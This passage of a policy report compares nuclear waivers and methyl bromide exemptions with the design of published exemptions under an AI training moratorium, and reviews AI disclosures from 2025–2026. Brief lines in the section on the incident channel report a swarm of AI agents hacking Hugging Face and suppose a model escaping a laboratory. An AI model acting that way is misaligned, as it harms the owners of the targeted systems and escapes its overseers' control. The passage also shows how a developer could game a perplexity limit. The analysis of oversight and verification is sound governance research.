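| Pakistan | The same waiver as India | November 2005 at the latest | July 2005 | Reaction to an exemption it would have discovered anyway |
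| Israel | Access to civil nuclear trade | March 2007 at the latest | July 2005 | Probably the same |
| China | To sell Pakistan two more reactors | 2003 by its own account, otherwise October 2008 | July 2005 | Existing policy, probably encouraged by the waiver |
| Brazil | A nuclear submarine | 1970s | September 2021 | Existing plan |
| Iran | A nuclear submarine | 2012 | September 2021 | Existing plan |
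| South Korea | A nuclear submarine | 2003 | September 2021 | Existing plan that AUKUS made more achievable |
| Japan | Possibly a nuclear submarine | September 2021, soon after AUKUS | September 2021 | Perhaps a reaction to an exemption it would have discovered anyway |

None of the seven clearly learned of an exemption only because somebody published an official record of it. For four of them, or three if China's account of 2003 is wrong, the plan predated the exemption. Pakistan has the strongest matching claim, and it was comparing itself with India, a powerful neighbour with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's relationship with India resembles the one between the United States and China over AI more than Brazil's relationship with Australia does.

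The seven cases show that some states respond to an exemption by claiming the same one, but not how often this happens, because they include only countries that drew attention to themselves. Many others saw the same exemptions and asked for nothing.

Publication seems to have influenced how countries asked for exceptions. South Korea could study Australia's legal route, and Pakistan could compare its record with India's list of commitments. Published AI exemptions might likewise help later applicants write better applications, including some that deserve to succeed. A developer that wanted to train a medical model could see what safeguards an earlier applicant had accepted and offer the same ones.

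### How far the conditions held

The Indian waiver limited other states' formal claims to the same treatment quite well. It named one country and listed promises that Pakistan would have found hard to match. One was to keep enrichment technology from spreading, and it had emerged in early 2004 that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, had sold that technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Any new waiver also needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither Pakistan nor Israel has obtained one.

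But the conditions on India did not restrain China, which supplied Pakistan by reinterpreting an older exception. An exempted party can also use its first exemption as grounds for a second. India soon wanted more than the waiver had given it, and in 2010 Barack Obama backed its bid to join the suppliers' group. China blocked the bid in 2016 because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

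Hibbs and two colleagues suggested in 2011 that the group should replace special treatment with published criteria, which is roughly what Pakistan had requested. Countries would then know how to qualify, and the group could set the standard high, but it would have to approve any country that met it, including some it might rather refuse. Anyone designing an AI moratorium would face the same choice. Exempting a single company by name is likely to draw complaints of favouritism, but a published standard would encourage every company that can meet it to apply. If many companies can afford the training runs, the standard would also need to limit total computation.

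The promise that AUKUS was a one-off proved much weaker than the Indian waiver, because it depended on one American administration and the next could drop it without anyone's consent. The two vetoes in the November 2025 draft treaty would prevent either the United States or China from dropping a similar promise about AI exemptions on its own.

South Korea has accepted one limit that Australia did not. It told the IAEA that it would use low-enriched uranium, according to Edaily's *IAEA, 한국 핵잠 첫 보고서…"안전조치 협력 만족" 평가* (2026). American and British submarines run on weapons-grade fuel. South Korean officials hoped the limit would soften resistance abroad. It came from South Korea's own situation, not from any condition placed on Australia. Australia's arrangement was still unfinished in June 2026, three months before South Korea applied, so South Korea had no final terms to meet. Neither nuclear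 exception has an expiry date or a regular review, unlike the pesticide exemptions, which declined under public review.

### Whether anyone could have kept the exemptions secret

The Indian exemption could not have stayed secret for long, because India's purchases of foreign power stations would have been very hard to hide. New Zealand's disarmament minister also described the talks in a press statement before the decision (Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008)). The Arms Control Association had the final text on its website by 7 September, a day after the group adopted it. The official version, the IAEA's *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008), came out on 19 September, after journalists had been writing about the text for almost two weeks.

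Submarines take even longer, because they require decades of shipbuilding, crew training and public spending. Countries in the treaty also have to notify the IAEA and make a special arrangement with it, as its director general, Rafael Grossi, explained in June 2026 (Prokerala's *South Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026)). The AUKUS governments did keep their negotiations secret for some months. When they announced the result, France lost a contract worth tens of billions of dollars and recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra. France was angry about the deception as well as the lost contract, so even temporary secrecy damaged relations.

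Everyone knew the exemptions existed, so governments could realistically choose only how much to reveal about them. They kept the details secret. Nobody has published the designs of the submarine reactors, and the suppliers report their sales to India only to one another.

An AI exemption would be much easier to hide from the public than a nuclear one. The training run might take only a couple of weeks, and it needs no vote in a legislature. Competitors might learn of it only when the company sold the model, or never. So the nuclear cases can't show how many companies and smaller countries would make matching claims if exemptions stayed confidential. The comparison is closer for the main rival, China, which helped to adopt the Indian waiver before the public could read it and would have a similar role in American exemptions under the draft treaty.

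## Methyl bromide: published exemptions to a chemical phase-out

Exemptions for methyl bromide were routine, whereas nuclear exceptions are rare and governments negotiate each one separately. For 20 years, governments applied for methyl bromide exemptions annually, technical experts reviewed the applications, and anyone could read the applications and the results.

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Growers injected it into the soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes, and millers used it to kill pests in flour mills. Some of the gas reaches the stratosphere, where its bromine destroys ozone about 60 times as efficiently as chlorine does. The ozone layer blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage it. They added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992.

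Developed countries had to stop producing and importing the gas by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 2015. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, lists three exempt uses: making other chemicals, treating traded goods for pests ("quarantine and pre-shipment"), and any use that the protocol's members agree is "critical".

### How a critical-use exemption worked

An American strawberry grower who wanted to keep using the gas had to apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the government accepted the case, it nominated the use to the other members of the protocol. If they approved it at their meeting, the EPA issued a rule allowing the gas to be produced for that use. Each round took up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

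To get an exemption, a government had to determine that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market, and show that the users had no technically and economically feasible alternative that suited their crop and was acceptable for health and the environment. The members would then permit new production only if users had minimised their emissions, existing stocks were too small, and somebody was working on substitutes.

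Each government judged the market disruption for itself, and a committee of experts checked the rest of the request. *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), explains that the committee could recommend less than a government had requested. For example, if a grower planned a heavier dose than the committee's standard rate, the committee reduced the amount unless local rules required the higher dose. It used the last approved amount as the baseline for the next request, and governments were supposed to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances.

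The secretariat published a summary of each nomination on its website before the members made their decision. It had ten days to post the summary, which gave the crop, the tonnage and the reasons why alternatives would not work. The members' decisions listed the approved tonnage by country and crop. The last of them, *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes in 2025 for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers.

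### Twenty years of exemptions

The table gives amounts in tonnes. The critical-use figures come from TEAP and include developing countries from 2015. The quarantine figures from 2010 come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). For earlier years there is only a rough level, based on the Ozone Secretariat (2023), which puts quarantine use at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades.

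| Year | Critical use nominated | Critical use approved | US share of approved | Quarantine and pre-shipment use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 60% | about 10,000 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 60% | about 10,000 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 74% | about 10,000 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 77% | about 10,000 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 81% | about 10,000 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 84% | 10,956 |
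| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 88% | 9,700 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 79% | 8,854 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 92% | 9,823 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 91% | 11,122 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 51% | 8,174 |
| 2016 | 763 | 658 | 36% | 8,351 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 | 0% | 9,899 |
| 2018 | 299 | 245 | 0% | 10,684 |
| 2019 | 147 | 117 | 0% | 8,993 |
| 2020 | 111 | 89 | 0% | 9,540 |
| 2021 | 90 | 70 | 0% | 10,573 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 | 0% | 7,867 |
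| 2023 | 54 | 53 | 0% | 7,973 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0% | 8,003 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0% | not yet complete |

No government asked for a critical-use exemption in 2026, and TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that part of the phase-out complete.

The decline came mostly from smaller requests rather than outright refusals. From 2005 to 2014, nominations fell by 97%, while the members approved about 86% of the tonnage nominated. The US share rose because other countries gave up the gas sooner. The European Union had 4,393 tonnes approved for 2005 and requested nothing for 2009.

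### The early disputes

The first exemptions were so contentious that governments held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle them. The United States had requested 10,754 tonnes for 2005, more than all other applicants combined. It eventually received 9,553 tonnes, or 37% of its consumption in 1991, the baseline year. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997) had set its ceiling for 2003 and 2004 at 30%. The United States therefore had permission to use more in 2005, the first year of the ban, than it could have produced or imported in 2004.

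Later figures do not support the American campaign group PANNA's claim that the exemptions would nearly double US use, which was 7,674 tonnes in 2002. The 2005 exemption was about a quarter larger than that, and growers used 7,170 tonnes of newly produced or imported gas under it. They may also have used gas from older stocks.

Those stocks caused a more serious dispute. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US exemption for 2005. Since the rules allowed new production only if stocks were too small, critics could reasonably ask why the United States needed any new production. The members did expect some of the exemption to come from stocks, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) released 611 tonnes from them. But the stocks belonged to private companies, and TEAP accepts that growers with exemptions could not always obtain them.

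In the published accounts for 2005, the United States left blank the amount of methyl bromide it had on hand at the start of the year. Readers could see how much new gas American growers had received, but not how much old gas was already in the country. The EPA published the companies' combined stocks on its own website in 2006. An AI register would have a similar gap if it listed new training runs without mentioning that the applicant already had a model that could serve the same purpose.

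American tomato growers also objected that their competitors in Mexico, a developing country, could keep using methyl bromide for ten more years. They were complaining about the treaty's timetable, which everyone knew, so keeping exemptions confidential would not have prevented the complaint. But it shows that a rival's commercial advantage can increase demand for exemptions.

### Whether countries copied each other

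Publishing the exemptions did not set off matching claims like Pakistan's after the nuclear deal with India. Eight developed-country applicants, counting the European Union as one, requested exemptions for 2005, and no others joined them in later years. Israel's request rose by 14% for 2007, but the 250 tonnes it added to fight broomrape, a parasitic weed, more than account for the increase.

Developing countries had an even better opportunity to copy, because they could read ten years of published exemptions, most of them American, by the time their own ban began in 2015. Only Argentina, China and Mexico received exemptions for that year, and South Africa joined them in 2016. Their combined exemptions never exceeded 388 tonnes in a year.

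Funding helped keep the number of exemptions down, because a country that can get help with a substitute has less reason to ask for an exemption. By the end of 2013, the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries had approved more than $120 million for 239 projects to replace methyl bromide, according to *Phasing out Methyl Bromide in developing countries*.

The test for an exemption probably mattered too. A government had to show that its own growers had no alternative to the gas. It could not qualify by pointing to a competitor's exemption, and a competitor who managed without the gas was evidence against its request. Members also had to submit information on alternatives to a public database, which the committee could compare with each request.

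Canada's last exemption, for example, was for a single nursery on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government had banned the main chemical substitute to protect groundwater. The committee replied that growers elsewhere in Canada used the substitute, that the nursery's existing mixture already contained some of it, and that years of testing had found none of it in the groundwater. It also pointed to growers who raised runners without soil. The nursery was already testing that method indoors, and Canada promised not to apply again.

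An AI moratorium could use a similar test, requiring applicants to show that no smaller run or existing model would do. A Chinese company then could not get an exemption merely by citing one granted to an American company. But it would be much harder for a committee to judge whether a smaller model could have found the same medicine than whether strawberries will grow without a fumigant, which it can judge by looking at farms that have tried it.

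### The use that needed no approval

Quarantine and pre-shipment treatment stops pests from travelling with timber, fruit and other goods. Each government decides which treatments qualify, without needing anyone's permission, and reports the total afterwards. Between 2010 and 2024, methyl bromide use for these treatments fell by 27%, while approved critical uses fell by 99.9%.

Each country's quarantine total is also published every year, but this has not been enough to end the use. In 2024, India used 1,707 tonnes and the United States 1,625. Lack of publicity therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The quarantine entries are less informative than those for critical uses, which named the crop and gave reasons, so more detail might have created more pressure.

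Substitutes explain some of the difference. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, cocoa beans, pistachios and golf courses among the uses that dropped off because users had found alternatives. Exporters are less free to switch because the importing country often decides which treatment it will accept. India, for example, required logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping.

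Even so, governments that wanted to cut quarantine use have often managed to. The European Union ended all its uses in 2010, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2019). China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014 but only 2 tonnes in 2023, because it had switched to heat. New Zealand went from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 tonnes in 2022. Exporters there stripped bark from logs, used another gas in ships' holds and captured methyl bromide before it could escape into the air, partly because of stricter limits on emissions. (They also arranged for some logs to be fumigated on arrival in India, which moved the pollution without ending it.)

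For pre-shipment treatment, TEAP considers several substitutes at least as effective as methyl bromide, and safer. So substitutes exist for much of this category, but nobody has to prove each year that they won't work. In *Decision XXI/10*, the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol only encouraged members to adopt them.

Fumigation of nursery soil offers the best comparison because countries put it in different categories. The United States classes it as quarantine use, while every other country treated it as an ordinary use that needed a critical-use exemption. Canada and Australia had to justify their strawberry nurseries' use to the committee repeatedly, and both have now stopped requesting exemptions. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine exemption in 2009. Their use seems to have declined since, but TEAP has no accurate figures. The comparison suggests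 that review at least makes governments explain themselves, and that an exemption without review attracts uses that would otherwise need review.

The draft AI treaty of November 2025 could have the same weakness, because it gives some kinds of training a presumption of approval. Companies would have good reason to describe their runs as safety evaluations or medical research.

### Separating publication from review

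Review also reduced requests before they became public. For 2010, American users asked for 13,002 tonnes. *2010 Methyl Bromide Usage Newer Numerical Index (BUNNIE)* (2008) shows that the US government cut this to 3,999 tonnes, or 31% of the request. The government finally nominated 3,299 tonnes, which the other members cut by only about 2%.

Officials may have been strict because they knew foreign experts would examine the request, or because they knew it would soon be on a public website. Some users had probably asked for more than they needed, so officials might have made many of the cuts anyway. Isolating the effect of publication would require a similar set of requests that the same committee reviewed in confidence, and no such set exists.

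On this evidence, annual review did more than publication to reduce exemptions, and it could succeed only where substitutes were available. Publication seems to have done little harm and may have helped by showing applicants what others had achieved. It also let outsiders follow the decline in exempted tonnage, although TEAP warns that a smaller exemption does not prove that growers have switched to an alternative, because they may be using up old stocks.

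### What the record missed

TEAP reports that surveys have found people using methyl bromide in sectors with neither an approval nor an exemption. Researchers have also measured unexplained emissions in China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Even the lower figure is about 1,400 times Canada's last exemption. Nobody has identified the source, so it would be premature to call this cheating, but the published exemptions did not reveal these emissions. Scientists found them by measuring the air, a method that can't detect a covert AI training run.

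Classification can also determine whether a country has broken the rules. Sri Lanka first reported its 2024 consumption as an ordinary use, for which its limit was zero. It then corrected the report and confirmed that the gas was for quarantine and pre-shipment, which made the same consumption legal. In August 2026 the secretariat was still waiting for Argentina to explain why it had exceeded its limit of zero in 2025.

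### What was at stake

No party to the protocol feared that an exemption would give another party a decisive military lead. When Spain's strawberry growers were allowed 556 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, growers elsewhere risked losing some sales at most. Unlike some entries for AI training runs, the published entry revealed nothing that a competitor could copy, because methyl bromide was an old product that competitors already knew how to use.

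Governments could also tolerate a delay. If the committee refused a request, growers might lose part of a harvest, but their government could apply again the next year. A government that thought a rival's exempted training run might decide a war would be much less willing to accept a committee's opinion that it had a feasible alternative.

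## What AI developers and governments have disclosed since 2025, and how rivals responded

In four episodes since January 2025, a developer or government disclosed something about its AI or proposed a way to do so. None involved an exemption from a binding halt on training. Rivals could already train any model without permission, so they had nothing to gain from claiming a matching exemption or training in secret.

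Timing alone cannot prove influence either, because AI companies release products so often that one always follows a disclosure. Better evidence would be a rival changing an existing plan or naming the disclosure as its reason for acting.

### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on the training method. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct ones.

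The $5.6 million training cost that made headlines was for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek had published the figure in late December 2024 in its technical report on V3. It priced 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour and acknowledged that this left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of turning V3 into R1, about $294,000, until September 2025.

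Outsiders could check part of this with arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations (FLOP). The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 343 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, or 17% at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work, and both percentages are believable.

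Nobody could check how many other chips DeepSeek had. On 23 January Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not admit it because US export rules barred it from buying them. He offered no proof. DeepSeek's figures for one training run were credible, so critics instead questioned what the figures left out. Scher and colleagues expect a similar response when states voluntarily declare their chips.

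The V3 figures had been public for a month when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on 27 January. By that day, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in Apple's US store. The delay suggests that investors reacted more to a product they could try than to published figures, which are all that an entry in a register of exemptions would contain.

| Date in 2025 | What US firms and officials did | Were they already doing it? |
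|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward | No, he was responding to R1 |
| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model | Yes, in December it had promised the model for about the end of January |
| 4–6 February | Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year | Probably, since Microsoft had announced $80 billion on 3 January |
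| 6 February | OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Perhaps, but Altman gave R1 the credit |
| April | The US government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partly, since it had restricted chip sales to China from 2022 |
| 5 August | OpenAI released two models that anyone could download | No, it had last released a large language model this way in 2019 |

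OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule, so the launch is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's influence than the change in how OpenAI displayed its models' reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek's R1 showed all of its reasoning, and Altman wrote on 31 January that this had changed OpenAI's thinking. In the same online discussion, he said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. DeepSeek's openness therefore seems to have made OpenAI somewhat more open, as well as more hurried.

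Other developers also copied R1's method. Within about a week of the release, the AI platform Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the unreleased parts of the training process. It could do so because DeepSeek had described its method.

A consistent effect on American policy is harder to find. Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and officials tightened the chip rules that April, then relaxed them in the summer. By November 2026 China could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, according to Scott Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne. The H200 is more powerful than the H20.

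Some people also used the same figures to support views they already held. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's model was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly on trend. He concluded that export controls were more important than ever, but he had already argued for them in a newspaper two weeks before R1 came out.

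OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. China called the charge groundless.

### Claude Mythos Preview

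In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not sell the model to the public because it was too good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations, including its competitor Google, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. At least one rival developer could therefore use the model, while those without access could only read about it.

Anthropic reported that in one test, Mythos Preview produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, compared with twice for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Most of them were still unfixed, so the company couldn't describe them without helping attackers.

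For some of these flaws, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April.

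A register of exemptions could use the same method. The secretariat would publish a hash of the full entry when it approved a run, and the entry itself after the run ended. It would have to add random text to the entry before hashing it, or a competitor could hash plausible entries until one matched. The hash would not show that the entry was true or that the list was complete.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its latest model with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. OpenAI had opened its vetting programme in February, so Anthropic may have influenced the timing more than the plan. Both companies limited access to their most permissive hacking tools, and a moratorium's designers would welcome that kind of matching.

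Governments mostly responded by preparing defences. Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the risk. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it was the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. That test mattered because the institute, unlike Anthropic, had no interest in making the model sound formidable.

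A second outside check, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), had more mixed results. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the model's practical gain in finding them was unclear.

The hacking ability of OpenAI's models then rose quickly. In December the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. A race set off by Anthropic's announcement could explain this rise, but the rise could also have happened without one. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary frontier model would have reached its level by about November. OpenAI reached that level sooner and then surpassed it, so rivalry may have sped up its work, but other factors may have too.

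Anthropic held back this class of model only briefly. On 9 June it released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### A proposed limit on capability

The third episode began on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure.

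Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the tester records the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. For n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)<sup>−1/n</sup>

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is 2.83. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would bar models from scoring below a set value. The measure is attractive because it gives one number for very different language models and usually falls predictably as developers add computation.

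Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A developer could game the limit. Suppose it is 3, which the model above has crossed, and the developer alters the model so that a tenth of its probability always goes to nonsense words. Every useful probability falls by a tenth, and the perplexity rises to 3.14, which is legal. The model's most probable next word is still the same, so it can be just as useful. An inspector who could examine the model would probably notice the trick, but a reader who saw only the published score would not.

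Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. This training can make a model much better at writing software or solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If a register counted only final training runs, developers could similarly move computation into experiments or, unless a separate limit applied, into post-training.

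Anthropic's reply is the clearest case of one developer's public move leading another to disclose something. It came within four days, used the measure OpenAI had suggested, and directly addressed OpenAI's purpose. The wish to slow down predated this exchange. Amodei had called for a safety slowdown on 12 September, and in July leading figures from all the major developers had asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Anthropic also probably had the figures already, since developers routinely track how well their models predict text.

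By 5 December the figures had been public for a day, too soon for anyone to have changed a training plan in response. If several companies publish comparable scores, each will see more clearly how close its rivals are. In some of the race models, competitors cut safety when they have this information.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China agreement of September 2026 was a promise of later disclosure to one government rather than to the world. It grew out of the May summit in Beijing. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

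On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the trade talks there (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments confirmed the channel for reporting AI incidents and promised another round of talks.

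The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet did not define an incident, and quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

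The definition will determine how much the channel reveals. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The published wording does not make clear whether the United States would have had to report this, though it seems an obvious candidate for an alert. A report could also expose a country's AI capabilities. If China warned that one of its models had escaped from a laboratory, the United States would learn what that model could do.

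Chinese negotiators apparently saw the gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary from Wallstreetcn, cites people involved in the talks as saying that time was short and the two sides had left the specifics for November. The commentary suggests that the two sides should then agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.

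Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires both countries only to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, not to trust each other. Named contacts and agreed procedures could help them establish the facts early in a crisis. However, earlier lines of communication have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said the plan did not involve private companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident. He expected the plan to do little to reduce competition.

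Events in November bore him out:

- On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).
- On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.
- On 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
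- On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

The chip restrictions continued an American policy that began in 2022, and they followed a scandal at Nvidia, so they were not a response to the channel. But they show that agreeing to exchange warnings had not made Washington less determined to stay ahead.

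Before Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, the United States and China had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024 on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed that agreement as a basis for wider military talks.

It is less clear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. In a 24 November column for Caixin, a Chinese business publication, Gilad Abiri still described it as set for that month and suggested that it should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By 5 December neither government seems to have announced that a separate round had taken place. Officials may have treated the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, or held a separate round without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit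 in Miami in mid-December.

Neither government is known to have sent an alert through the channel, so it offers no evidence yet about how either responds to the other's disclosures.

### Claims that both governments could check

On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, including specialists from both countries. To move the discussion beyond warnings, the paper draws on past cooperation to ask what the United States and China could verify about each other's AI. The researchers argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its promises, and so widen the range of risks on which the two can cooperate.

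To do that, the two governments would first have to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. An inspector would know what to measure and what would count as a breach if the claim were "This run used less than 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on the chips in this building", but not if it were "We develop AI responsibly". Most disclosures since 2025 fall between the two. DeepSeek's figures allowed some checking, while the incident channel does not yet have an agreed definition of an incident.

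Shih and colleagues describe three complementary ways to check a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For an exempted run, oversight could mean an inspector reading the logs. Proof could mean a cryptographic demonstration that the run stayed within its limit, without showing the code. Infrastructure could mean monitoring built into the chips or the data centre. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

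They also point out that it matters who develops the tools. If an American company built the monitoring device for a Chinese data centre, China would reasonably suspect that it collected more than it should, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese device. Joint development would let engineers from both countries examine the design before either government had to rely on it. Governments could start by sharing less sensitive material. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of emerging threats and of the best ways to detect dangerous capabilities, with experts discussing the less sensitive topics in unofficial meetings.

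The two countries have tried joint technical work before. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and demonstrated a system in Beijing in 1998. The exchange collapsed the next year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapon designs.
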